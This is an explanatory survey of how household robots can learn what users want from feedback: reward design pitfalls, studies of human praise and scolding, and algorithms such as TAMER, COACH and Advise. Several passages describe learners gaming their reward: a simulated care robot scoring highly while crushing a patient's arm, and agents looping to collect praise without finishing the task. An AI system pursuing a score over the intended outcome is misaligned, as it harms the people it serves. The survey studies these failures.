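# Teaching household robots what people want through everyday feedback

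## The problem of telling a robot what to do at home

Learning from human feedback is a family of methods by which a robot adjusts its behaviour to a person's reactions, whereas older robots followed programs that engineers had written in advance. In a home, that person, the *user*, normally has no training in robotics or programming. But the user can praise or scold the robot, choose between two ways of doing something, or push the robot's arm aside. The robot has to infer what the user wants from this feedback, which researchers call *value learning*.

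Robot makers have traditionally relied on teams of specialists to program each installation. Gombolay notes in *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability* that this has been worthwhile only where volumes are large and the product hardly changes, as in car making. A kitchen meets neither condition. In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues start from the view that no amount of programming or training before delivery will be enough in homes, because the robot will meet situations nobody foresaw and users have different preferences.

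After breakfast, a kitchen table might hold a dirty plate, a half-finished mug of tea that somebody means to come back to, a child's drawing, and some post that must stay there until someone answers it. The user tells the robot to "clear the table". Anyone who lives in the house knows that this means the plate, but the sentence doesn't contain that information. To program this, the user would have to write down that half-full mugs stay unless it is evening and the tea is cold, that drawings stay unless the child has moved on to another one, and so on for every object that might ever land on the table. The list has no natural end, and the user would think of most of it only after the robot had got something wrong.

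### Writing a score instead

The usual alternative to writing rules is to score the robot's behaviour and let it search for the behaviour that scores highest. This is called reinforcement learning. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as where the plate is, how full the mug is and where the robot's gripper is. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as closing the gripper. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A *reward function* gives a number to each state and action, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers over a stretch of behaviour, with later ones usually counting for less. If nobody has written a reward function and the robot has to estimate it from the user's reactions, the estimate is a *reward model*.

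Suppose a designer gives one point for each object that leaves the table and multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step of delay. A policy that puts the plate in the dishwasher and stops has a return of 1. A policy that then drops the mug, the drawing and the post in the bin has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, so the robot bins them. The user might instead give one point for the plate and subtract two for each of the other objects. The first policy would still earn 1, but the second would earn 1 − 1.8 − 1.62 − 1.46 = −3.88. The learning works with either score, but the designer's score doesn't measure what the user wants.

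*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts such mistakes into three types, each of which could occur with the table. The designer may reward the right things but give them the wrong weights, such as too much for speed and too little for avoiding breakages. The designer may reward a different concept from the one intended, such as "empty" instead of "tidy". Or the score may cover too small an area, so that a robot gets full marks for moving everything from the table to the floor.

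These problems are hard to catch in advance. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, and that it can mislead the robot in any other. They propose treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of those situations. If the designer had pictured only crockery, a robot built this way would become cautious when it first came across a child's drawing. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) adds a second reason, which is that people accept a reward function when every behaviour they believe the robot might choose under it would suit them, but their beliefs about the robot may be badly wrong. For example, "Empty the table" sounds safe to someone who has never imagined that the robot might tip the table over.

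Professionals also struggle to specify what a machine should do. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had arrived at their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 experts a toy problem in which a simulated creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The creature can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it should spend as many of 200 time steps as possible without being hungry. The experts only had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, yet 53% wrote a reward function whose highest-scoring behavior was not what the task called for.

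The experts went wrong partly because they treated each number as a rating of how good a situation is, whereas the algorithm adds the numbers up. Someone teaching a robot to clear the table could easily make the same mistake by giving it a tenth of a point for every second its gripper holds a plate and one point for putting the plate in the dishwasher. Ignoring discounting, a robot that just stands holding the plate has earned more than the dishwasher's point after eleven seconds, and its total keeps growing. Since specialists got only four numbers on a grid wrong, a lay user has little hope of writing a correct reward function for a kitchen.

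Language models can now write the reward code. In *Text2Reward* (2023), a user describes the task in ordinary words, a language model turns the description into reward code, the robot trains on it, and the user watches a video of the result and comments. The user no longer has to program, but the request may still differ from what they want, since people seldom say exactly what they mean the first time. For example, someone who asks a robot to open a cabinet may not mention whether to pull the handle or the edge of the door.

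*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares six published methods for writing and revising rewards automatically, shows how wide the gap can be. Some of the resulting policies scored well but behaved terribly. A simulated care robot that had learned to scratch a patient's itch earned a high score even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Two of its authors also rated videos of the trained robots. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether a robot had done its task, but at only 0.54 on whether it had done it in the way they expected. Two raters are very few, but it makes sense that whether the plate is gone should be an easier question than whether the job was done the way it should be.

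### What to do, how to do it and what must never happen

A well-known textbook rule is that a reward should specify what to achieve but not how. Booth and colleagues quote this rule and observe that practitioners rarely follow it. It would be a poor rule in a home anyway, because users have at least three kinds of wishes.

People care which tasks the robot takes on. *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (2024) collects remarks from real users, one of whom wants the robot to water the plants during the week but only give a reminder at weekends, when there is time to enjoy doing it. People also care how the robot does a task. Another user is happy for the robot to fold the laundry, but not while the user is standing at the closet, where space is tight. One of the default preferences in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (2025) is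 that things on a tidied table should lie flat rather than in a stack. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) observes that people usually object to something about using an object (that it is sharp, hot, noisy or messy) rather than to the object itself.

In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) formalize the difference between "which" and "how" by using two reward functions. An ordinary reward function r(s, a) scores an action a in a state s. Their first function, r_H(o⁻, s, o), scores the choice of the next subtask o, given the state and the previous subtask o⁻, so it can express an order, such as plates before wiping. The second, r_L(s, o, a), scores an action while the robot is doing subtask o. They prove that the pair can express strictly more than the single function can. For example, lifting the mug is fine if the robot is lifting it to wipe underneath and wrong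 if the robot is collecting things for the dishwasher, but a score that depends only on the state and the action must be the same for both lifts.

People also want to forbid some actions outright. One user in the 2024 collection says that the robot should never operate the stove, whatever the recipe. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) writes prohibitions into the instructions for a language model that plans a home robot's actions. For example, the robot must never create a fire, flooding or slip hazard, or deliberately damage property. Reward functions handle prohibitions badly because they let rewards offset penalties, so 101 points for clearing up quickly outweigh a 100-point penalty for soaking a drawing in tea. Feedback works even less well, because the user scolds the robot only after the drawing is wet. People probably have to state prohibitions in words beforehand.

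### Behaviour and the values behind it

A user's reaction may teach a robot which actions the user wants or which outcomes the user is after. Gombolay distinguishes between aligning the robot's behaviour, which means getting a policy that takes those actions, and aligning its values, which means working out those outcomes. He thinks a robot needs both.

Suppose a user scolds the robot each time it reaches for a half-full mug on the table. A robot that has learned only a behaviour will leave half-full mugs on that table alone. That may be all the user needs, and the robot doesn't have to know why the mug matters. But the behaviour gives it little guidance when it finds a glass of juice on the arm of the sofa, and it will still leave the mug there the next morning, when the tea is cold and everyone wants it cleared away. A robot whose reward model includes something like "people want to finish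 their drinks" can work out what to do in both cases.

Learned values may also outlast the teaching. In *Value Internalization* (2024), simulated agents learned navigation tasks from another party's approval. When the approval stopped, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent unlearned the behaviour, while an agent that had built an internal model of the approval kept it. This matters at home because users get tired of giving feedback, although there were limits to how far the second agent generalised.

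However, the robot may infer the wrong value. *APRICOT* (2024), a system that learns where people like their household things to go, starts from the fact that several preferences can explain the same demonstrations. For example, "leave unfinished drinks", "leave anything hot" and "leave whatever belongs to Dad" could all fit what a robot sees over a week of breakfasts. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows mathematically that even a reward model with a low error on the data it has seen can produce a policy far worse than the best one available, mainly because a robot pursuing the learned score moves into situations that the data did not cover. The robot carries a mistaken value into new situations, whereas the harm from a mistaken behaviour stays close to the situation where the robot learned it.

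### The case for asking people to judge

Users who can't write down what they want may still be able to recognise it. As Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) put it in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, not everyone is an expert, but "everyone's a critic". To demonstrate a task, a person must control the robot and do the task well through it, which is tiring at best and impossible if the robot has more joints than a joystick can handle. To explain a task, a person needs a robot that understands explanations, which was hard to build in 2009 and is much easier now. A critic only has to signal whether things are going well or badly. A signal of liking or disliking what the robot just did is called *evaluative feedback*.

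The argument about demonstrations still holds. Bıyık reports in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that engineers commonly adapt today's general-purpose robot models to a new task with hundreds of demonstrations by skilled operators. He thinks people often find it easier to choose the better of two robot movements than to guide the arm through even one.

Feedback that is easy to give is not always good to learn from. Baraka and colleagues note that evaluation is simple but gives little specific guidance, and that the same action may get different verdicts from different people, or from one person who has stopped paying attention. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) proposes training novices, on the grounds that their rewards teach the robot more once they have had some practice. This is sensible, but it gives up part of the original promise that people could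 teach a robot without being trained themselves.

### From clickers to chat assistants

The idea of teaching robots through feedback came from animal training. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) described a mobile robot that learned several tasks from well-timed rewards. In *Robotic clicker training* (2002), Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues used a method from professional dog training to teach AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The trainer clicks at each step towards the desired trick and gives the real reward at the end. A patent on an *autonomous robot* (2006) gives the example of a dog that learns to dig through the intermediate steps of sitting and saying hello. In their review of this early work, Knox and colleagues also describe Cobot, a software agent that adapted its behaviour to rewards from people in the text-based virtual world LambdaMOO. They also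 cover a 2006 experiment by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal in which people trained a simulated agent in a virtual kitchen. Knox and colleagues themselves developed TAMER, a framework in which the machine learns to predict the trainer's feedback and takes the action it predicts will get the best feedback.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior, asked which looked better, and trained the agent on the answers. OpenAI later applied the same method to text, first to summaries and then to the models behind ChatGPT, and learning from comparisons became a standard part of building chat assistants. Progress was slower in homes. In 2024 Gombolay still described interactive robot learning as confined to research laboratories.

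### One bit at a time

The oldest doubt about teaching robots through everyday feedback is whether it provides enough information. A signal with two possible values, "good" or "bad", carries at most one bit, and only when both values are equally likely. If the robot is already doing well and the user says "good" nine times in ten, each verdict carries about 0.47 bits on average.

Suppose twenty kinds of object turn up on the table, and the robot must learn whether each stays or goes. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to sort them. A robot that starts with no idea needs at least 20 verdicts if each gives one bit, or about 43 if each gives 0.47 bits, even if the user never makes a mistake. If the answer for each object also depends on whether it is morning or evening, the robot needs twice as many verdicts, and that covers only one table. Bıyık concedes that each choice or rating gives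 little information, so a robot may need many more of them than demonstrations, which is itself impractical for ordinary users.

A robot may need fewer verdicts if it is learning a value. If it is considering only eight candidate rules, including "leave what people haven't finished with", three well-chosen verdicts can identify the right one, provided it is among the eight. That rule then also covers objects that have never been on the table. A robot can also arrive with a *base policy*, the general skill it has before it meets its user, so nobody has to teach it that plates go in dishwashers. Chat assistants could also draw on the pooled judgements of a great many people. Pooled judgements help a home robot learn what to do with plates, but not whether it may move a particular family's post.

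The count also depends on the robot knowing what each verdict was about. When a person gives a "bad" verdict as the gripper closes on the mug, they may be judging the tea or the plate that the robot chipped a moment before.

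## What people mean when they praise or scold a robot

Even if the robot knows which action a "bad" was about, it still has to work out what the user meant. The simplest approach is to turn "good" into +1 and "bad" into −1, then use ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the total. This would work if people commented only on what the robot had just done, judged the same action the same way every time, and remembered that the robot was adding up their feedback, but experiments suggest that they do none of these things reliably.

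### Praise for what comes next

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied this with the computer game Sophie's Kitchen, in which 18 people taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Players could send a message between −1 and +1 at any moment by dragging the mouse, and could click on an object to make the message about it. The researchers told players that they could use these messages to give Sophie feedback but could not tell her what to do.

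Many players tried to tell Sophie what to do anyway. Feedback about an object should concern the object Sophie has just used, but for 8 of the 18 players, less than half of this feedback did. The clearest cases involved the empty bowl and the empty tray. Praising an empty bowl that is still on the shelf makes sense as a hint to pick it up, but not as a comment on what Sophie has already done. Fifteen players gave rewards of this kind.

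A user might say "good" as the robot reaches for a dirty plate. If the robot has just poured a half-finished mug of tea into the sink, an algorithm that credits the last completed action will learn to pour away tea.

Players also praised more than they scolded. On average, 69.8% of a player's messages were positive, and most players gave more praise than scolding even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage Sophie, or may have given up on scolding because it got no visible reaction. Either way, people didn't use "good" and "bad" as simple opposites. *Socially guided machine learning* (Thomaz, 2006) describes follow-up studies with 200 people, which found that a robot can learn more efficiently if its algorithm interprets praise and blame differently.

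The players adapted to Sophie as well. Many stopped sending messages about particular objects, as these messages had no special effect on the learning. They also gave more feedback as training went on, and by the third quarter many were sending about one message per action. In interviews, players said they had realised at some point that their feedback was helping. However, they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so they were not all novices. An ordinary household might take longer to work out how its robot learns.

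### Praise is not payment

A robot that maximises praise can go badly wrong even if every piece of feedback is sensible. Suppose the user says "good" (+1) when the robot lifts the plate and again (+1) when it puts the plate in the dishwasher, which ends the task. If the robot puts the plate back on the table, the user says a mild "no" (−0.5). As before, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9.

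Lifting the plate and loading it has a return of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. But the robot could also keep lifting the plate and putting it back. Each round of two steps is worth 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, and each round counts for 0.81 times as much as the one before. Repeating this for ever has a higher return, 0.55 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.89, and the plate never reaches the dishwasher. Researchers call this a *positive reward cycle*. The user could break it by scolding harder (anything below −0.71 would work here) or by no longer praising the lift, but would do so only if they thought of feedback as a kind of wage.

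Most people don't seem to think of it that way. For *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to train virtual dogs. The dogs had to follow a path to a house on a nine-tile grid without stepping into the garden. After each step, the participant set a slider that ranged from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) to a few treats (+1).

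For 36 of the 39 participants, the feedback added up to a positive total for a dog that walked most of the way to the house, cut back through the garden to the start and set off again. The average total for one loop was 1.20. Participants believed that such totals matter to dogs, since about nine in ten thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises (−1 + 2 = +1) to nothing at all.

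Ho and colleagues conclude that people use feedback to communicate. On this account, "good" means "that was the right step", and the learner is supposed to work out what the teacher has in mind. This describes only some of the participants well. Seventeen people rewarded right steps and punished wrong ones, as predicted. Another seventeen rewarded more or less any step along the path, including steps away from the house, so their "good" was closer to "that's allowed". Only one person gave feedback that would suit a learner that maximises reward.

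In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people change how they give feedback once a dog starts to exploit it. They used three groups of 180 people, and each person trained one learning algorithm over ten "days" of at most ten steps each. Some of the algorithms maximised reward. The others started with a list of up to 2,592 policies the teacher might have in mind, and after each piece of feedback they raised the probability of the policies that would explain it.

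People kept every kind of learner on the path, but they could reliably teach the whole task only to the learners that treated feedback as evidence. The reward maximisers tended to stay on the path collecting praise without going into the house. The teachers did not cut their rewards in response, and in one of the three groups they were most generous to the algorithms that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting the teachers. A simulated teacher that mainly rewarded entering the house could teach all the algorithms, so the task itself was not too hard. Results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to keep his muddy feet off a white carpet.

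This is good evidence about what people mean by praise, although the learners were cartoon dogs and a cartoon child rather than robots. Maximising praise doesn't always fail, since 17 of the 18 players taught Sophie to bake even though it ran on an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Baking may offer fewer chances to undo and repeat steps, because eggs can't be removed from batter once they are mixed in. Clearing a table offers many, because a robot can put down almost anything it has picked up.

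*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) argues that learners also do better if they treat feedback as information. A toddler who takes her mother's encouragement as a sign that she is on the right track will keep trying to open a box after her mother leaves the room, much like the agents in *Value Internalization* that had built an internal model of approval.

### The same step can earn praise or blame

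*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people don't always give the same feedback to the same step in the same situation, so "good" doesn't simply mean "that was right". Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green tiles. In the first two rounds, the dog either cut straight across the green ("bad"), avoided it by a needlessly long route ("alright") or took the best route ("good"). In the third round, every dog took the long route. The experimenters compared the feedback people gave to the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

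| How the dog had behaved before | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if it was an improvement and to scold it otherwise. The "bad" group differed from each of the other two by a statistically significant amount, but the difference between "alright" and "good" was not significant. Individual responses varied a lot, with standard deviations above 20 in every group. In their description of the experiment, MacGlashan and colleagues don't state how many people took part.

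They propose that people's feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than what the learner's current policy would do on average in the same situation. They built a learning algorithm, COACH, on this idea. The idea explains why the sign flips, but it doesn't fit all the numbers. A dog that takes the long route for the third time is doing exactly what it usually does, so the action's advantage is zero, yet people gave it −18.3. Perhaps they were annoyed that the dog wasn't learning.

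Feedback goes out of date as users come to expect more of a robot. A user whose robot used to drop plates may say "good" when it first sets one down safely beside the dishwasher. Two months later, the same user may say "bad" when it does the same thing, because by now it should be putting the plate inside. An algorithm that averages the two responses learns nothing from them because they cancel out.

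### Silence, delay and fading feedback

Users also often give no feedback. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues studied what this silence means, using a game where a virtual dog has to chase off rats that arrive from different sides. Trainers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Some rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones. Others only rewarded, so their silence meant "wrong", or only punished, so their silence meant "fine".

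Silence can therefore be evidence that a move was right or that it was wrong, depending on the trainer's habits. Suppose a trainer stays silent after 10% of the moves they consider right and 90% of the moves they consider wrong, and misjudges 8.5% of moves, the average error rate Loftin and colleagues estimated in their first two studies. The probability of silence is then 0.915 × 0.1 + 0.085 × 0.9 ≈ 0.17 after a right move and 0.83 after a wrong one. Silence from this trainer multiplies the odds that the move was wrong by about five. If the trainer had the opposite habit, silence would multiply the odds that the move was right by about five. If the trainer stayed silent 10% of the time regardless of the move, silence would carry no information about whether it was right.

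These habits are not equally common. In the first two studies, silence meant "wrong" in 125 training sessions and "fine" in only 6, while in 93 sessions the trainer usually responded to both right and wrong moves. But many of these trainers came from online groups for dog trainers, who often learn to reward rather than punish. In a third study, with 211 people from Mechanical Turk, trainers usually responded to both kinds of move in 446 of the 519 sessions that counted. Whether they were training a dog or a robot made no significant difference. In the first study, about one in six of the trainers who began by only rewarding had also started to punish by the end.

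Participants in such a study sit in front of a screen and have agreed to watch. In a home, silence will often mean that the user is on the phone or in another room, and a robot that treats it as a judgment of its behavior will learn from feedback the user never gave.

MacGlashan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work with TAMER, estimate that when people do respond, they do so about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the action. The physical robot they trained made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a "bad" referred to something it had done 6 to 24 decisions earlier. They therefore apply each piece of feedback to a decision a fixed number of steps back and, more weakly, to the decisions before it. This helps when feedback follows an action, but when people praise an action in advance, as Sophie's players did, it moves the praise even further from the action they meant.

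Several studies have also found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. They may be tired, or there may be nothing left to correct. If their feedback reflects advantage, it should fade even if they never tire. If loading the plate is worth 10 and leaving it is worth 0, a robot that loads it half the time averages 5, so loading it has an advantage of 5. That advantage falls to 1 once the robot loads the plate nine times in ten, and to 0 once it always does.

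The evidence fits this explanation fairly well. In one of the 2019 experiments by Ho and colleagues, 41 people trained a virtual dog that behaved perfectly for seven days in a row. Their rewards for intermediate steps shrank steadily but were still about 0.4 on the twelfth day. Tiredness is a poor explanation, because participants had to respond to every step and giving a small reward took about as much effort as giving a large one. Loftin and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which trainers who had gone quiet gave more feedback again when the learner was made to err. Sophie's players gave increasing feedback, and their learner kept making mistakes for a long time.

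But these sessions were short, and participants were often paid. Over months in a home, users will surely get tired too. The robot needs to tell whether a user has stopped correcting it because they are happy with how it clears the table, or because they are tired and may be putting up with it binning the post.

### Thumbs up or marks out of ten

A wider scale might let users say more with each response than a choice between good and bad. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, compared the two with 90 people from Mechanical Turk, who watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a green button. Half of them judged each clip as good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. The second hundred clips were identical to the first hundred, but the participants weren't told this.

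| Type of feedback | Share of repeated clips that got the same answer |
|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| 0 to 10, exactly the same | 25.2% |
| 0 to 10, at most one point apart | 58.2% |
| 0 to 10, at most two points apart | 77.7% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the wider scale is about as consistent as a choice between "good" and "bad" if ratings within two points of each other count as agreement. This allowance doesn't make agreement by chance more likely, since random ratings would agree only about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices between "good" and "bad". Using the wider scale also took hardly any longer, with the whole session lasting just under 30 minutes in both groups.

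It is worrying that people reversed nearly a quarter of their "good" and "bad" verdicts on identical clips, in a task about as simple as a robot's task can be. If these reversals were all independent slips, each verdict would be wrong about 14% of the time, and even a verdict equally likely to be "good" or "bad" would carry about 0.42 bits of information rather than 1. The twenty kinds of object on the kitchen table would then need at least 47 verdicts instead of 20. Some of the reversals probably happened because people changed their standards, since most participants' average feedback shifted between the two halves, more often up than down.

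People also use scales differently. A 6 may be criticism from someone who usually gives 8s and 9s, but praise from someone who usually gives 3s. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Yu and colleagues found that a typical participant's ratings differed significantly from those of 84% of the others in the same group. With "good" and "bad", the figure was 58%.

Their method, STEADY, works this out for each person separately:

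1. It sorts the first 20 ratings into a positive and a negative pile, depending on whether they are above that person's average.
2. It puts each new rating in whichever pile keeps the two piles further apart. (The measure is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one would have to shift the numbers in one pile to make it look like the other.)
3. It gives the rating a weight, which is larger if the rating lies on the far side of its pile's centre, away from the other pile.
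4. If a rating could plausibly belong to either pile, it moves an extreme value from one pile to the other to reduce the overlap.

The learning algorithm then receives a "good" or "bad" with a strength attached. Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER learner on each participant's feedback and ran it on the real robot, where scores could range from −50 to 14. Learners with STEADY scored 4.22 points more on average than learners trained on "good" and "bad", and 5.12 more than learners trained on the raw ratings. So the gain came from interpreting each rating relative to that person's other ratings, not from the wider scale alone. The test covered only one button-pressing task, in half-hour sessions. STEADY also assumes that every user gives both good and bad ratings, so if a satisfied user gives only 8s and 9s, it could treat the 8s as "bad".

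### What a learner has to cope with

Taken together, these experiments set the requirements for any algorithm that is to learn from an untrained user:

- Praise may be about the next action and not the last one. When it is about the last one, it arrives up to a second late.
- Feedback is a message about what the user wants. If the robot treats it as something to collect, it may never finish the job.
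- "Good" can mean "right", "allowed" or "better than yesterday", and the same user may mean different things by it at different times.
- Praise is more common than blame, and users differ in how they use a scale.
- The robot has to learn what silence means from each user, including when it means nothing.
- Users contradict themselves, even about identical behaviour in very simple tasks.
- Teaching has no clear end. Broekens, in *Robot Learning from Feedback*, notes that reinforcement learning usually separates a learning phase from a performing phase, whereas people go on giving feedback to a robot that is already at work. The robot must also work out whether a reaction was meant for it at all, because a user who groans over the breakfast table may just have opened the post.

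## Learning a policy from praise and scolding

The designer of a robot that learns from "good" and "bad" must decide how it will interpret these words. Researchers have treated "good" as a reward to add up, a label on the robot's last action, evidence about which action the user considers correct, or an estimate of the action's advantage over what the robot usually does. Each interpretation leads to a different algorithm, and these algorithms can draw opposite conclusions from the same feedback.

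Adding up the feedback is the simplest of the four answers, and Sophie learned to bake this way. MacGlashan and colleagues mention two other cases where it had some success, controlling a prosthetic arm and the chat agent Cobot. But it leaves the robot open to positive reward cycles. The other three answers don't treat praise as something to accumulate.

### Predicting the user's reaction

Knox and Stone (2008) based *TAMER* on the idea that a person who reacts to an action has already considered its consequences. Someone who says "bad" as the robot tips out their tea is already thinking about not being able to finish it. So the robot only needs to predict the person's reaction, without working out the consequences itself.

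TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, does this in a loop, which Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, set out line by line. At every time step, the program does the following:

1. It collects any feedback that has come in since the previous step.
2. If there was some, it subtracts the feedback it had predicted for the previous action. The difference is the prediction error.
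3. It corrects its predictions by a fraction of that error, the *step size*.
4. It looks at the new situation and predicts the feedback for every available action.
5. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose the program predicts 0.6 for putting a mug in the dishwasher, and the user says "bad" (−1). The error is −1.6, so with a step size of 0.5 the prediction falls to −0.2. If the prediction for leaving the mug alone is 0, the robot will leave the next one alone. The correction also affects predictions for similar mugs, because the program bases them on *features*. These are the aspects of a situation it can take into account, such as how full the mug is.

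If the user has given no feedback, the program skips steps 2 and 3. Knox and Stone chose this because a silent trainer may not be paying attention, or may be satisfied and have stopped training. This keeps the robot from learning from silence when no one is there, but it also means the robot may miss the disapproval of a user who only ever praises and shows displeasure by staying silent.

The program never tries an action just to see what happens. Knox and Stone found that their tasks didn't require this, because trainers scold an action they dislike until the program predicts better feedback for another action and tries that instead. However, this relies on the trainer knowing that a better action exists. If a user is happy to find the plates stacked by the sink and hasn't thought of asking for more, the robot will keep stacking them there.

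People also take time to react, so a robot that acts several times a second has to work out which action a reaction was about. Researchers call this *credit assignment*. TAMER assumes that each reaction is about a single recent action and divides the credit according to how likely each candidate is. If f(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds, an action that began t₂ seconds ago and ended t₁ seconds ago gets the share

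c = ∫ f(x) dx, from t₁ to t₂,

and the shares add up to 1. Knox and Stone give no credit to anything less than 0.2 seconds old, because nobody reacts that fast.

Suppose all delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds are equally likely. The robot knocks a plate against the dishwasher rack for half a second, then starts closing its gripper on the mug, and 0.3 seconds later the user says "bad". Grabbing the mug gets (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.6, or about 17%, of the blame, and knocking the plate gets 83%. If the user was worried about the tea, most of the correction goes to the wrong action. Repetition should correct this, because the user will object to the mug on other mornings when no plate is involved. It doesn't help with praise given in advance, because an action that hasn't happened yet gets no credit.

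### From Tetris to a real robot

Knox and Stone first tried TAMER on the computer game Tetris, with nine trainers, four of whom had no background in computer science. After two practice runs, the trainers' programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. The fastest-learning self-taught program in the comparison cleared 5 lines in its third game and took about 120 games to reach 50. One variant of it cleared about 42 lines in its third game but then lost the ability to play. Other programs eventually overtook TAMER, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most of TAMER's trainers had stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could get it to play any better.

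In a second task, a simulated car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. It acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge a single action, so the program had to spread each piece of feedback over several recent actions. Nineteen people trained it. Over the first five attempts, their cars did better than a self-taught program tuned to do well over twenty attempts, and they did about as well after that. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen, which is encouraging for household users, though four is a small sample.

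Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, then moved TAMER to Nexi, a wheeled robot of the MDS (Mobile-Dexterous-Social) type. Nexi's learning program received only two numbers, the distance and the angle to an object that the trainer could move around, and chose between turning left, turning right, driving forward and staying put. The trainer taught it five behaviours without any change to the algorithm:

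- going up to the object
- stopping about two feet away, as people do in conversation
- looking away from it
- turning from side to side in a "tantrum" unless the object was in front of it
- moving off when the object came up behind it, as if the two were magnets

Active training took 27.3 minutes for the first behaviour and between 4.7 and 9.5 minutes for the others. Knox was the only trainer, so the experiment shows that one algorithm can learn several behaviours from feedback, but not that a novice could teach them.

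Nearly all the failed sessions went wrong because what the trainer saw didn't match what the program recorded. Nexi took a moment to start moving visibly after choosing a new action, so the program could apply feedback to the wrong action. When the object left the tracking cameras' range, the program kept using its last known position, so the trainer was judging a situation the program hadn't recorded. Knox and colleagues made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds and added an alarm for when the cameras lost the object.

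There are many more chances for this kind of mismatch in a kitchen. If the robot's camera mistakes a half-full mug for an empty one and the robot clears it, a sensible "bad" will teach it to leave empty mugs on the table. Knox and colleagues also planned to have Nexi signal what it was about to do, so that the trainer could object before any harm was done. That would suit people who already tend to comment before the robot acts.

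TAMER deliberately considers only the reaction to the next action, which amounts to multiplying all later rewards by zero. This protects it from positive reward cycles, because later praise can't make a bad step look worthwhile. But the user also has to teach every step. If the user said "good" once the table was cleared, the robot would learn only that its last movement was right. Knox and colleagues describe a version that also counts later rewards, and so could learn from praise for the result, but it had succeeded only in a grid world with 30 states and needed more work before it could handle anything bigger.

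### Counting votes for the right action

In *Policy Shaping*, published in 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues stopped treating feedback as a quantity. In their algorithm, Advise, each "right" or "wrong" is a piece of evidence about which action the user considers correct. They assume that there is one such action in each state and that each label agrees with the user's real opinion with probability C. If Δ(a) is the number of "right" labels that action a has received minus the number of "wrong" ones, then the probability that a is the correct action is proportional to

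C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(the sum of Δ over all the other actions).

With two possible actions and C = 0.8, each extra "right" label for one of them multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. At C = 0.5 the labels carry no information, so the formula gives both actions the same probability however many labels there are.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on tiny versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. The program also learned by trial and error from the score, and it multiplied the probabilities it learned from the teacher by those it learned from the score. The table shows how much the teacher helped, where 0 means no better than learning without a teacher and 1 means the highest possible total score.

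| Teacher | Game | Advise | Feedback added to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on every move, always right | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Comments on every move, always right | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Comments on half the moves, right 80% of the time | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Comments on half the moves, right 80% of the time | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Advise was clearly better with a perfect teacher, but with the more realistic one it was better only in Frogger. It also had help that a home robot wouldn't get. Griffith and colleagues gave the algorithm the true value of C and left credit assignment for later work, and a kitchen has no score for the robot to learn from alongside the feedback. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz later used a neural network to extend the method to situations that vary continuously, again in simulation.

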